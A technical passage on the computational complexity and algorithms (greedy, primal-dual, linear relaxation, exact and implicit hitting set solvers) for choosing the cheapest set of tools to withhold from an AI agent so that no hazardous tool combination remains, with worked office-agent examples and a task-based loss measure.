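OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof translates 3-SAT into unique games in polynomial time. Khot and Regev had already translated unique games into hitting set, so the d − ε limit now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

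| Largest hazard | Factor known to be NP-hard to beat before October 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 capabilities | √2, about 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 capabilities | 2 | 3 |
| 4 capabilities | 3 | 4 |
| any size, m hazards | about ln m | about ln m |

The old value for pairs came from a 2018 theorem about a close relative of unique games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes a direct proof of the new value that doesn't use the conjecture and holds even when all capabilities cost the same. For triples, an algorithm with a guarantee of 2.5 was not previously known to imply P = NP, but now it is.

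If every hazard takes one member from each of three separate groups, such as the tools for the three functions in a data leak, a method due to László Lovász gives a better guarantee, a factor of 1.5. Guruswami, Sushant Sachdeva and Rishi Saket showed that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out any further improvement, so this limit too now depends only on P ≠ NP. A browser that both takes in content and sends it out belongs to two groups, so the better guarantee doesn't apply to a list that includes such tools.

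A guaranteed approximation factor can be nearly useless on a small problem. The office agent's largest hazard has three members, so a factor of 3 would allow a cost of 30, only 1 less than the cost of withholding all six capabilities.

The factor also applies to the value the agent loses, so it guarantees little about the value the agent keeps. If the smallest possible loss is half the agent's value, a factor of 2 allows the deployer to withhold everything. Guaranteeing the retained value is much harder. David Zuckerman proved that even when every hazard is a pair of capabilities and all n capabilities are equally valuable, it is NP-hard to guarantee a retained set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest safe one.

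### When only a few capabilities have to go

A long list is easier to handle if the deployer needs to withhold only a few capabilities. Parameterised complexity is the study of how running time depends on a parameter, here the number withheld, k, separately from the length of the input. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length. The function f may grow very fast as k increases, but a longer list adds relatively little to the running time.

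If every hazard contains at most d capabilities, a branching search can find a set of at most k capabilities that hits every hazard, if one exists. It picks a hazard that the withheld set doesn't yet hit and tries withholding each of its members in turn. Each branch repeats this with another unhit hazard until it has hit every hazard or withheld k capabilities. The search tree has at most d^k leaves, or 2^k when the hazards are pairs. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the case of pairs as its introductory example. With triples and k = 10, the tree has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves, however many capabilities or hazards there are.

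For the office agent with k = 2, the search could begin with {W, M, E}:

- Withholding W leaves {K, E} and {S, K}. Trying K hits both, while trying E leaves {S, K}.
- Withholding M leaves {W, P} and {K, E}, among others. These two have no member in common, so one more capability isn't enough.
- Withholding E leaves {W, P} and {S, K}, which also have no member in common.

The search therefore finds {W, K} and proves that no other pair works. But k counts capabilities rather than cost, and a deployer who stops at the smallest k that works would miss the cheapest repair, {P, S, E}, which has three members. Every capability costs at least 2, so any repair cheaper than {W, K}, which costs 12, has at most five members, and the search can stop at k = 5.

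Branching loses its advantage when hazards can have any size, because a hazard with 50 members creates 50 branches. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows showed that this general problem is complete for a class called W[2]. This class contains W[1], whose standard hard problem is to decide whether a graph has k points that are all connected to each other. Most researchers believe that problems complete for W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, and this assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], plays much the same role here as P ≠ NP does in ordinary complexity theory. If it is true, no algorithm can solve the general problem in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input's length. Trying every set of k capabilities would mean checking about 17 trillion sets for 100 capabilities and k = 10.

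### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness doesn't determine whether an exact algorithm needs 2^n steps, 1.1^n steps or fewer. Researchers used to answer such questions with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) time. The translation from 3-SAT to pairs creates only 2n + 3c capabilities, and the number of clauses, c, can first be reduced to a fixed multiple of n, so a subexponential-time algorithm for pairs would have contradicted the hypothesis.

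The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared a day later, refutes it independently. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm without human input, and the result has been formalized in Lean 4. OpenAI's Lean version covers a slightly slower algorithm than its manuscript, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, but that algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

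The new algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) time. This running time is *subexponential*, usually written 2^o(n), because the exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks as n grows. But the fraction shrinks so slowly that, ignoring constants, the exponent for a million variables is only about 3% smaller than n.

#### Faster algorithms for small hazards

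A subexponential algorithm for hazards of bounded size follows. Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, study Karp's exact-one version of the problem. Two of the lemmas they use also solve the version that matters for safety, at least when all capabilities cost the same:

1. Give each capability a variable that is true if the deployer withholds it. Each hazard becomes a clause that requires at least one of its members to be true, so no clause has more than d variables.
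2. Express the limit "at most k withheld" as a circuit that adds up the variables. This needs only a fixed multiple of n further variables.
3. Run the new counting algorithm on the result. It accepts any fixed clause size and any number of clauses, and a positive count means that a suitable set exists.

The total running time is 2^o(n) for n capabilities. Chen and colleagues also describe an encoding for whole-number weights of moderate size, which would allow capabilities to have different costs.

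Large hazards can be handled too if there are few of them. Another construction in the paper by Chen and colleagues replaces each large clause with small ones, adding about one variable per large clause. A list of m hazards of any size therefore takes 2^o(n + m) time, which is subexponential in n if m is at most a fixed multiple of n.

A speedup in terms of k is harder to get. Firbas and Sorge (2026) explain in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* that the translation must produce a formula whose size is proportional to k. This works for pairs because a method that George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter published in 1975 decides all but at most 2k capabilities. Pairs therefore take 2^o(k) time, apart from a polynomial factor. For triples, the standard preprocessing can leave a number proportional to k² undecided, so the same argument gives no improvement on 3^k.

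#### Which lower bounds survive

| Hazards | Lower bound that relied on ETH | Status |
|---|---|---|
| pairs | no 2^o(n) or 2^o(k) algorithm | false |
| at most d members | no 2^o(n) algorithm | false |
| any size | no 2^o(n) algorithm | follows from FPT ≠ W[1], with a technical condition |
| any size | no f(k)·n^o(k) algorithm | needs a new assumption |

The bound in n still holds when hazards can be any size, because the problem then includes satisfiability with clauses of any length. As before, each variable becomes a pair {a(i), b(i)}, each clause becomes one hazard, and the budget is one capability per variable. Molter lists an earlier result that a 2^o(n) algorithm for this kind of satisfiability would imply FPT = W[1], provided one can compute how large n must be before any given saving takes effect.

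The last bound in the table means that trying all sets of k capabilities is close to the best possible method. The bound would follow from a hypothesis Stefan Szeider has proposed about finding a clique with one point in each row of a k × k grid. The new algorithms aren't known to contradict it.

The refutation of ETH also refutes SETH, a stronger hypothesis. SETH implied that no algorithm solves hitting set in 2^(cn) time for any fixed c < 1. That bound is false when hazards have bounded size and unproved when they can be any size. A related assumption about satisfiability with clauses of any length is still open, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

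Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only fixed-power savings in the exponent. If it holds, no algorithm for pairs runs in 2^O(k^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. This excludes an exponent of k^0.99 but still allows k / log k. Most of the old lower bounds still hold in this slightly weaker form.

*Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (2026) uses ETH and SETH to prove limits on how fast an algorithm can find the *largest* minimal hitting set. This is the largest set of capabilities that an administrator could withhold and still find that no capability in it can be restored. The refutation removes the proofs of these limits, but the limits could still be true, since it doesn't by itself supply an algorithm that beats them.

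The failure of ETH doesn't affect NP-completeness, the approximation limits in the table above or the W[2] result, since none of them used ETH. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it had been one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], which can still be true even though ETH is false.

The new algorithms also don't help solve real problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that type improves on existing methods for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

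### When the hazards exist only as rules

So far the hazards have been listed explicitly. If the deployer has only rules, checking a proposed repair is still easy, because computing the closure of the retained set once shows whether it reaches a harm. Deciding whether any repair fits within a given budget is therefore still in NP.

But a guarantee that depends on the number of hazards may become nearly worthless when there are many. The ten-step attack, with two interchangeable tools for each step, had 2¹⁰ minimal hazards. A version with s steps has 2^s, so ln m is about 0.69s. If all tools cost the same, withholding everything costs s times as much as the cheapest repair, so a guarantee of 0.69s is only slightly better than withholding everything.

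Exploiting the rules can't give a good guarantee in general, because of what it takes to put a harm out of reach. Every rule that leads to the harm must have at least one premise out of reach. The same condition applies to each premise in turn, and if the agent could start with a premise, the deployer must also withhold it. When the rules have no cycles, these conditions form a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with no negation, whose inputs are the capabilities the deployer withholds.

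The translation also works in reverse. An "or" becomes one rule with several premises, because blocking any one of them is enough. An "and" becomes several rules with one premise each, because the deployer must block all of them. Choosing what to withhold therefore includes the *minimum monotone satisfying assignment* problem, which asks how few variables must be true to satisfy a formula without negation.

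An explicit list corresponds to the simplest hard formulas, in which one "and" joins several "or" groups. Formulas with more layers are harder to approximate. Dinur and Shmuel Safra proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−o(1))) of the minimum, where n is the size of the formula. This factor eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n, although it grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor of (log n)¹⁰ for rules in general.

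Branching still works if every minimal hazard is small. At each step, the program computes the closure of the retained set. If the closure contains a harm, the program removes capabilities one at a time to find a minimal hazard, then branches on its members. With 30 capabilities, hazards of at most three members and k = 10, the search computes fewer than a million closures and never lists all the hazards.

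### The size of a real agent

These results describe how the difficulty grows on the worst possible lists, so they have little bearing on an agent with 30 tools and a short list of hazards. Such an agent has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible withheld sets, and an ordinary laptop can check all of them against the list in about a minute. The deployer can therefore find the cheapest set exactly, without approximation.

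Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. With 60 tools, a computer that checks a billion sets a second would need more than 36 years. But if no hazard has more than three members and ten withheld capabilities are enough, the branching search has at most 59,049 leaves.

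## Which algorithms find a cheap set, and how close to the cheapest do they come?

When exhaustive search and branching would both take too long, a deployer can use a fast method that may withhold too much, or a solver that finds the cheapest set but may take a long time. Some of the fast methods also give a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest set, so the deployer can calculate the most that the method's set could cost above the minimum.

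### The greedy method

The greedy method withholds one capability at a time. At each step it divides the cost of every remaining capability by the number of hazards that it would newly hit, then withholds the one with the lowest ratio. On the six-capability example, the ratios are:

| Round | W | M | E | P | S | K | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 9 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | K |
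| 2 | 3.33 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | | P |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | | 3 | | S |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 | | | | E |

E's ratio rises from 2.5 to 5 after the first round because K has already hit {K, E}, one of the two hazards that contain E.

The result is {K, P, S, E}, at a cost of 12. K had a low cost for the hazards it hit in the first round, but S and E, chosen later, hit both of those hazards too. A clean-up pass tries giving back each withheld capability and checks whether every hazard is still hit. Here it gives back K, which leaves {P, S, E} at the minimum cost of 10.

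Let k be the largest number of hazards that any one capability belongs to. Even without the clean-up, the greedy cost is at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum, and H(k) is at most 1 + ln k. Chvatal published the H(k) bound in 1979 in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, which credits Johnson and Lovász with the equal-cost case.

The proof splits the cost of each withheld capability equally among the hazards it newly hits. In the example, K costs 2 and hits two hazards, so {K, E} and {S, K} are charged 1 each. The other charges are 2 for {W, P}, 3 for {W, S} and 5 for {W, M, E}. The charges add up to 12, the cost of the greedy algorithm's set.

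1. Take any capability v that belongs to j hazards. When the greedy method hits the first of them, all j are still unhit, so withholding v would have cost w(v)/j per hazard. The method chose something at least as cheap, so the first hazard's charge is at most w(v)/j.
2. When it hits the second, at least j − 1 are unhit, so the charge is at most w(v)/(j − 1). This continues up to the last hazard, whose charge is at most w(v). The charges of v's hazards therefore add up to at most w(v)·H(j).
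3. Add up these totals for every v in the cheapest hitting set. Each hazard has at least one member in that set, so the sum includes every charge at least once. The greedy cost is therefore at most H(k) times the minimum.

W belongs to three hazards, so the bound for the office agent is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The cheapest set costs 10, so the bound allows a cost of up to about 18.3. The greedy method found a set that cost 12, or 1.2 times the cheapest, and the clean-up reduced the cost to 10.

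The greedy method sometimes does as badly as the bound allows. Suppose a shell costs 6.01 and forms one hazard with each of three other tools, which cost 2, 3 and 6. In the first round the shell costs 2.003 per remaining hazard, so the method picks the tool that costs 2. The shell's ratio then rises to 3.005, so the method picks the tool that costs 3. In the last round the ratio is 6.01, so it picks the tool that costs 6. The total is 11, although withholding the shell alone would have hit all three hazards for 6.01. The clean-up doesn't help, because each of the three tools is the only withheld tool that hits its hazard.

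Such cases seem unusual. The greedy algorithm gives good approximate solutions in practice, according to Karp's *Implicit Hitting Set Problems, Multi-Genome Alignment and Colorful Connected Subgraphs* (2010).

### Withholding fractions of a capability

The integer program requires each x(v) to be 0 or 1. Its *linear relaxation* allows any value from 0 to 1, as if the deployer could withhold a third of a tool. Algorithms can solve the relaxation in polynomial time. The relaxation's minimum is never above the integer program's, because every hitting set is also a solution to the relaxation.

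For the office agent, the relaxation gives x(P) = x(S) = x(E) = 1 and 0 for the rest. These values are all whole numbers, so {P, S, E} is a valid repair, and its cost of 10 is the lowest possible.

The relaxation often gives fractional values. Suppose a company requires any two of three managers to approve a large transfer, and the agent can use all three managers' accounts. Each account is worth 4 to the agent, and any two of them form a hazard. The relaxation withholds half of each account, for a total lost value of 6. An actual repair must withhold at least two whole accounts, which are worth 8.

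A simple way to turn the fractions into a real repair is to withhold every capability whose value is at least 1/d, where d is the size of the largest hazard. The values in each hazard add up to at least 1 and there are at most d of them, so at least one is 1/d or more, and the withheld set hits every hazard. Rounding raises each value by a factor of at most d, so the cost is at most d times the relaxation's minimum, and hence at most d times the true minimum. Räcke's *Basic Techniques* gives this proof for set cover.

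In the managers' example, d is 2, so rounding withholds all three accounts at a cost of 12, twice the relaxation's minimum. The clean-up then returns one account, which lowers the cost to 8.

If hazards are large, random rounding can give a better guarantee. In each draw, the program selects each capability with a probability equal to its fractional value. It makes ln(4m) draws, rounded up, where m is the number of hazards, and withholds every capability selected in any draw. One draw misses a given hazard with probability at most 1/e, so all the draws together miss it with probability at most 1/(4m). The chance of missing any hazard is then at most 1/4, and the program can check the result and try again if necessary. The expected cost of one attempt is at most the number of draws times the relaxation's minimum. With 1,000 hazards there are nine draws, so this improves on d only when hazards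 can have ten or more members.

### Prices and proofs of a lower bound

The *primal-dual method* has the same factor of d but doesn't need to solve the relaxation. It gives every hazard a price, starting at 0. The prices of the hazards that contain a capability may not add up to more than that capability's cost. A capability is *tight* when they add up to exactly its cost.

The method goes through the list of hazards. It raises each hazard's price until some member becomes tight, and withholds every tight capability. If a hazard already has a tight member, its price stays at 0. For the office agent, with the hazards in their original order, this gives:

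| Hazard | Cost not yet used up | Price | Becomes tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W, M, E} | W 10, M 9, E 5 | 5 | E |
| {W, P} | W 5, P 2 | 2 | P |
| {K, E} | K 2, E 0 | 0 | |
| {S, K} | S 3, K 2 | 2 | K |
| {W, S} | W 3, S 1 | 1 | S |

The method withholds {E, P, K, S} at a cost of 12. The clean-up returns K, as it did for the greedy method.

The prices add up to 10, which proves that no repair costs less than 10. Each member of a hitting set costs at least as much as the combined prices of the hazards that contain it. Every hazard contains at least one member, so the members together cost at least as much as all the prices combined.

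The factor of d follows from the same prices. Every withheld capability is tight, so its cost equals the sum of its hazards' prices. Adding up these costs counts each hazard's price once for every tight member, which is at most d times. The sum of the prices is at most the minimum cost, so the total is at most d times the minimum cost. In the example, only {S, K} has both a positive price and two tight members. Its price of 2 is counted twice, which makes the total 12 instead of 10.

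Räcke points out in *Rounding the Dual* that the argument requires only that the prices obey the rule, that the chosen capabilities are all tight, and that together they hit every hazard. The order in which the method visits the hazards doesn't matter.

The order can still affect the result. If the method processes {W, S}, {W, M, E} and {W, P} in that order, the prices are 3, 5 and 2. W and P become tight at the same time in the last step, so the method withholds {W, P, S, E} at a cost of 20. A clean-up that returns W first ends at {P, S, E}, but one that returns P first ends at {W, E, S}, the minimal set that costs 18. The clean-up should therefore try returning the most expensive capabilities first. The prices again add up to 10, so the deployer can at least see that a set costing 18 might be far from the cheapest.

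#### What an auditor can do with the prices

An auditor can check the prices by hand without trusting, or even knowing, the program that produced them. For each capability, they add up the prices of its hazards and compare the total with its cost:

| | W | M | E | P | S | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of its hazards' prices | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cost | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No total exceeds the cost below it, so the lower bound of 10 is valid. If a team complains about losing email, the auditor can confirm that no repair would have cost the company less overall.

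This proof still holds if the list of hazards is incomplete, because adding the missing hazards can only raise the minimum cost, though a repair based on the incomplete list may be unsafe. A false entry can't make the repair unsafe, but it may make the lower bound too high. The auditor should therefore also check that every hazard with a positive price is real, which the closure test does quickly.

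The greedy charges can also serve as prices if they are scaled down. The hazards of S have charges of 1 and 3, a total of 4, which exceeds its cost of 3 by a third. No other capability's cost is exceeded by as large a proportion. Dividing every charge by 4/3 therefore ensures that the charges on any capability's hazards total no more than its cost. The scaled charges for all the hazards add up to 9, so a deployer who ran only the greedy method would know that no repair costs less than 9.

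Prices aren't always enough to prove that a repair is the cheapest. The highest total they can reach equals the minimum of the linear relaxation, which can be lower than the cost of the cheapest repair. In the managers' example, the highest total is 6, with a price of 2 for each pair of accounts, but the cheapest repair costs 8. Proving that no repair costs less than 8 requires a search.

### Exact solvers

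Integer programming solvers combine the relaxation with *branch and bound*. If the relaxation gives some capability a fractional value, the solver splits the problem into one part where the deployer withholds that capability and another where the agent keeps it. It solves the relaxation of each part and splits again where necessary. It can discard any part whose relaxation costs at least as much as the best repair found so far.

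In the managers' example, one split is enough to show that no repair costs less than 8. If the agent keeps the first account, the deployer must withhold the other two, at a cost of 8. If the deployer withholds the first account, it must also withhold one of the others, and the total cost is again 8.

Another option is a MaxSAT solver, which takes hard and soft logical clauses. It must satisfy every hard clause and tries to maximize the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. Each hazard becomes a hard clause that requires withholding at least one of its members. Each capability becomes a soft clause that is satisfied if the agent keeps it, with the capability's cost as the weight.

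#### Shrinking the list first

Solvers usually simplify the list before they start searching. Bannach, Chudigiewitsch and Wienöbst, in *PACE Solver Description*, apply four rules, which assume that all capabilities cost the same:

1. If a hazard has only one member, withhold it.
2. If a capability belongs to only one hazard, and that hazard has other members, let the agent keep the capability.
3. If one hazard contains another, drop the larger one.
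4. If u belongs to every hazard that v belongs to, let the agent keep v.

Rules 2 and 4 can miss the cheapest set when costs differ. P belongs only to {W, P}, so under rule 2 the agent would keep P and the deployer would have to withhold W. By similar steps the deployer would also have to withhold K, giving {W, K} at a cost of 12, although {P, S, E} costs only 10. Rule 4 is then valid only if u costs no more than v, and rule 2 only if some other member of the hazard costs no more than the capability the agent keeps.

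The corrected rules still decide one capability in the example. The agent can keep M because E costs less and belongs to the only hazard that contains M. The first hazard then becomes {W, E}. Every hazard now pairs W or K with E, P or S, so computing a minimum cut finds the cheapest set without branching.

#### How large a problem can they solve?

The 2025 PACE challenge, an annual competition for solvers of hard problems, included hitting set with equal costs. Each program had 30 minutes on one processor core for each of 100 test problems. Grobler and Siebertz report in *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* that the two best programs each solved 79. One was the MaxSAT program by Bannach and colleagues. Between them, the teams solved 85 problems. The other 15 all came from Watts-Strogatz graphs, which start as a regular ring and then have some links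 moved at random. Most programs failed on even fairly small graphs of this kind, while many solved large road networks quickly.

More recent evidence comes from Djukanović, Vujičić Stanković and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red-Blue Separating Set Problem*. One of their tasks was to find the fewest words that distinguish every human text in a collection from every AI text. For each pair of texts, the chosen words must include at least one that appears in only one of the two, so each pair gives a set to hit. The best of their exact methods, with an hour of solver time for each problem, had these results:

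| Number of words to choose from | Average size of a set to hit | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 222 to 541 | 16 to 19 | 5 of 5 |
| 477 to 1,141 | 30 to 36 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,622 to 3,621 | 94 to 121 | 6 of 32 |

The ten smaller problems took at most 20 seconds each, not counting preparation, which took over half an hour for some of them. But a problem with fewer elements isn't always easier. The same method proved a solution optimal for only 92 of 200 random graphs with at most 500 points.

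None of these problems came from AI agents, whose hazards may be much smaller than a set of 100 words. In the word problems, the simplification rules were far more effective when the sets were small, removing between 13% and 94% of the sets in the ten smaller problems but at most 0.7% in the larger ones. This suggests that an exact solver could realistically handle an agent with several hundred tools and mostly small hazards, although somebody would have to test this.

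Fast programs that do not prove their answers optimal can handle much larger inputs. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) reports that, on 100 large PACE problems, released programs found valid hitting sets averaging about 192,000 elements in five to six minutes.

#### Asking the solver for more than one answer

A deployer may want to know which capabilities every optimal solution withholds. Djukanović and colleagues tested the same question in a problem about choosing words to distinguish pairs. They forbade each word of an optimal solution in turn and solved the problem again. Of 272 words, 113 belonged to every optimal solution, 151 were replaceable, and eight remained undecided. The number of pairs a word could distinguish did not show whether it was replaceable, because some words were unavoidable for a few pairs that hardly any other word could distinguish.

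For the office agent, keeping any one of P, S or E raises the minimum cost from 10 to 12, and the cheapest repair in each case is {W, K}. A manager can therefore see that keeping email adds two units to the cost and means the agent loses web access.

If people disagree about the costs, a program can find every minimal hitting set and let them choose. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025) does this by translating the input list into a logic program with exactly one answer for each minimal hitting set. The office agent's list has only four minimal hitting sets, but other short lists can have far too many to compare.

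#### Can the deployer trust the solver?

Most integer programming solvers use rounded decimal arithmetic, so they sometimes report a solution as optimal when it isn't. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) ran solvers on 1,786 optimisation problems from many fields. They found that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four of the problems. A version of the solver SCIP designed for exact arithmetic gave four wrong results.

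They found these errors with a method that writes a proof of each answer for a separate program to check. It solved 741 problems within an hour each, compared with 951 for the version that relied on Gurobi alone. Typically, writing the proof added about 11% to the running time, but checking it took almost six times as long as solving the problem. The checker confirmed 712 of the proofs within its limit of ten hours each.

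If a claim of optimality is wrong, the agent is less useful than it could have been, but the error doesn't make it unsafe as long as the withheld set hits every hazard, which is easy to check. The full proof of optimality matters mainly when a deployer has to show that no less restrictive repair was available and when the prices fall short of the repair's cost.

### Finding hazards only when they are needed

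All these methods start from a list of hazards, which can be far too long to write out when the hazards come from rules. The *implicit hitting set* method builds up the list gradually:

1. Find the cheapest set that hits every hazard found so far. At the start there are none, so the deployer withholds nothing.
2. Compute the closure of the retained set. If it contains no harm, stop.
3. Otherwise, shrink the retained set to a minimal hazard by removing one capability at a time. If the closure still contains a harm, leave the capability out, and if it doesn't, put the capability back.
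4. Add this hazard to the list and return to step 1.

For the office agent, take rules 2 to 7, which produce the original five hazards, and let step 3 try the capabilities in the order W, M, E, P, S, K:

| Round | Cheapest set so far | Cost | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 | {S, K} |
| 2 | {K} | 2 | {W, S} |
| 3 | {S} | 3 | {K, E} |
| 4 | {S, K} | 5 | {W, P} |
| 5 | {P, S, K} | 7 | {W, M, E} |
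| 6 | {P, S, E} | 10 | none |

The loop always ends. Each hazard it finds lies inside the retained set, so the current withheld set doesn't hit it. That hazard can't already be on the list, because the withheld set hits everything there. Since there are only finitely many minimal hazards, the loop eventually runs out of new ones.

When the algorithm ends, the withheld set is the cheapest safe repair. The last closure test has shown that the set is safe. Any safe repair has to hit every hazard, including those on the list, and this set is the cheapest that hits the listed ones, so no safe repair costs less.

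This proof assumes that step 1 finds a true minimum and that the closure test never misses a harm. If the test can miss one, the loop may stop while the agent is still unsafe. If the deployer runs out of time, the cost in the latest round is still a lower bound on the cost of the final answer. After round 5, for example, the deployer knows that no repair costs less than 7.

#### How many hazards does the loop need?

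The office agent is so small that the loop found all five hazards. The savings are much larger for the ten-step attack, which has 1,024 minimal hazards. If all the tools cost the same, the cheapest repair for that attack is to withhold both tools for one step.

Six well-chosen hazards are enough to force this answer. The first uses tool A at every step. Each step uses tool B in three of the other five hazards and tool A in the remaining two. There are exactly ten ways to choose three hazards out of five, so each of the ten steps gets a different choice. For any two steps, all four combinations of A and B then appear among the six hazards. Two tools from different steps therefore miss at least one hazard, which uses the other tool at both steps. The only sets of two tools that hit all six hazards are the ten correct repairs.

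The loop won't usually find the best six hazards, but it needs far fewer than 1,024. It never proposes withholding more than two tools, and only 201 sets of two or fewer tools are wrong, including the empty set. Each failure rules out at least the set just proposed, so the loop finds a correct repair after at most 201 failures.

Djukanović and colleagues saw a similar reduction in their larger word problems, where their best method added between 3.5% and 17.6% of the constraints that remained after simplification. The method keeps one search running and adds missing constraints as it goes, instead of restarting the solver in every round.

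Other solvers reduce the work in each round. Ihalainen and colleagues studied a method that collects several hazards before looking for a new hitting set. In the first round for the office agent, this method could find {S, K}, set both capabilities aside, and find {W, P} among the remaining four. A program can also use a quick approximate method in most rounds and run the exact solver only to improve the lower bound or confirm the final answer.

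#### Where the loop comes from

The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. Reiter's algorithm calls a theorem prover to find one set to hit, then creates a branch for each component in that set. It calls the prover again only if the components suspected so far don't explain the fault. The branching search that recomputes the closure at every step works the same way, using the closure instead of a theorem prover.

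In 1989 Russell Greiner, Barbara Smith and Ralph Wilkerson found and corrected an error in Reiter's algorithm, which could miss diagnoses if the prover returned sets that weren't minimal. The loop above stays correct even if step 3 stops shrinking early. But the larger hazards that result are easier to hit, so they rule out fewer wrong proposals and the loop may need more rounds.

Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues introduced the general problem under its present name in *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (2011), and gave a version of the loop that finds the optimum. One of their examples is removing points from a network until it has no cycles. There may be exponentially many cycles, but a quick search either finds a remaining one or shows that there are none. They note that the running time is exponential in the worst case, and that success in practice depends on which unhit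 set the test returns. Moreno-Centeno and Karp developed the approach further in *The Implicit Hitting Set Approach to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2013) and applied it to aligning several genomes.

#### A faster version that uses prices

The primal-dual method can also work directly from rules, because it needs only one unhit hazard at a time. In each round, it computes the closure of the retained set and shrinks any violation to a minimal hazard. It then raises that hazard's dual variable until at least one capability in the hazard is tight, and withholds the tight capabilities. Each round withholds at least one more capability, so n capabilities need at most n rounds, each with about n closure computations and no exact solver.

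For the office agent, with the same order of removal as before, the program finds {S, K}, {W, S}, {W, P} and {W, M, E}, at prices of 2, 1, 2 and 5. It then withholds {K, S, P, E}, and the clean-up returns K, leaving {P, S, E}. This repair costs 10, which equals the sum of the prices, so the program has proved it optimal without finding the fifth hazard, {K, E}.

It does even better on the ten-step attack when every tool costs 1. The first hazard contains one tool for each step, and the second contains the other ten tools. In each hazard, all ten tools become tight at a price of 1, so the program withholds all twenty. The clean-up then returns all but the two tools for a single step. Those two cost 2 in total, which equals the sum of the prices, so the program needs only two of the 1,024 hazards to find the cheapest repair and prove that it is the cheapest.

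The general guarantee is much weaker than this result. The largest hazard has ten members, so before the clean-up the cost can be as much as ten times the minimum, as it was here. If the tools had different costs, the clean-up might also stop at an expensive pair.

Random rounding is harder to combine with rules. *A New Approach for Approximating Directed Rooted Networks* (2024) describes a version for hazards that are not listed explicitly. It finds a set whose cost is at most the minimum multiplied by a constant times the logarithm of the number of hazards. To run quickly, it needs a fast way to check a fractional solution by finding a hazard whose capabilities have values that add up to less than 1. The closure test can't do this because it treats each capability as either present or absent. Checking fractions means finding the hazard with the smallest total, which is NP-hard for rules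 in general.

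## How should the loss of useful work be measured?

The methods so far give each capability a single weight for the useful work lost by withholding it, then add up the weights of whatever the deployer withholds. But an agent's value comes from the tasks it can do, and a task may need several capabilities. If the deployer withholds two capabilities that the same task needs, the sum counts the loss of that task twice.

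### Counting lost tasks

Let R(t) be the set of capabilities that task t needs, and let v(t) be the task's value. The agent loses the task if the deployer withholds any member of R(t). The *task loss* of a withheld set X is

L(X) = the sum of v(t) over all tasks t whose R(t) shares a member with X.

The office agent's costs could come from seven tasks, worth 26 in total:

| Task | Needs | Value |
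|---|---|---|
| research on the web | W | 10 |
| answer questions about old mail | M | 9 |
| pay an invoice and email the receipt | P, E | 2 |
| run a report and email it | S, E | 2 |
| log in to the company's own server | S, K | 1 |
| check which passwords expire soon | K | 1 |
| email reminders | E | 1 |

Withholding any one capability alone loses exactly its earlier cost. Without E, for example, the agent loses tasks worth 2, 2 and 1, a total of 5. The two measures differ when the deployer withholds several capabilities:

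| Withheld set | Sum of costs | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| {P, S, E} | 10 | 6 |
| {W, K} | 12 | 12 |
| {P, S, M, K} | 16 | 15 |
| {W, E, S} | 18 | 16 |

Withholding {P, S, E} loses 6 because the sum counts the invoice and the emailed report twice. If email is already withheld, withholding payments too loses no more work, because the agent's only payment task also needs email.

The same repair loses the least useful work under both measures here, but a small change in the values would change that. If web research were worth 7 instead of 10, the sum would be 9 for {W, K} and 10 for {P, S, E}. A deployer who relied on the sum would choose {W, K} and lose 9, although withholding {P, S, E} would still lose only 6.

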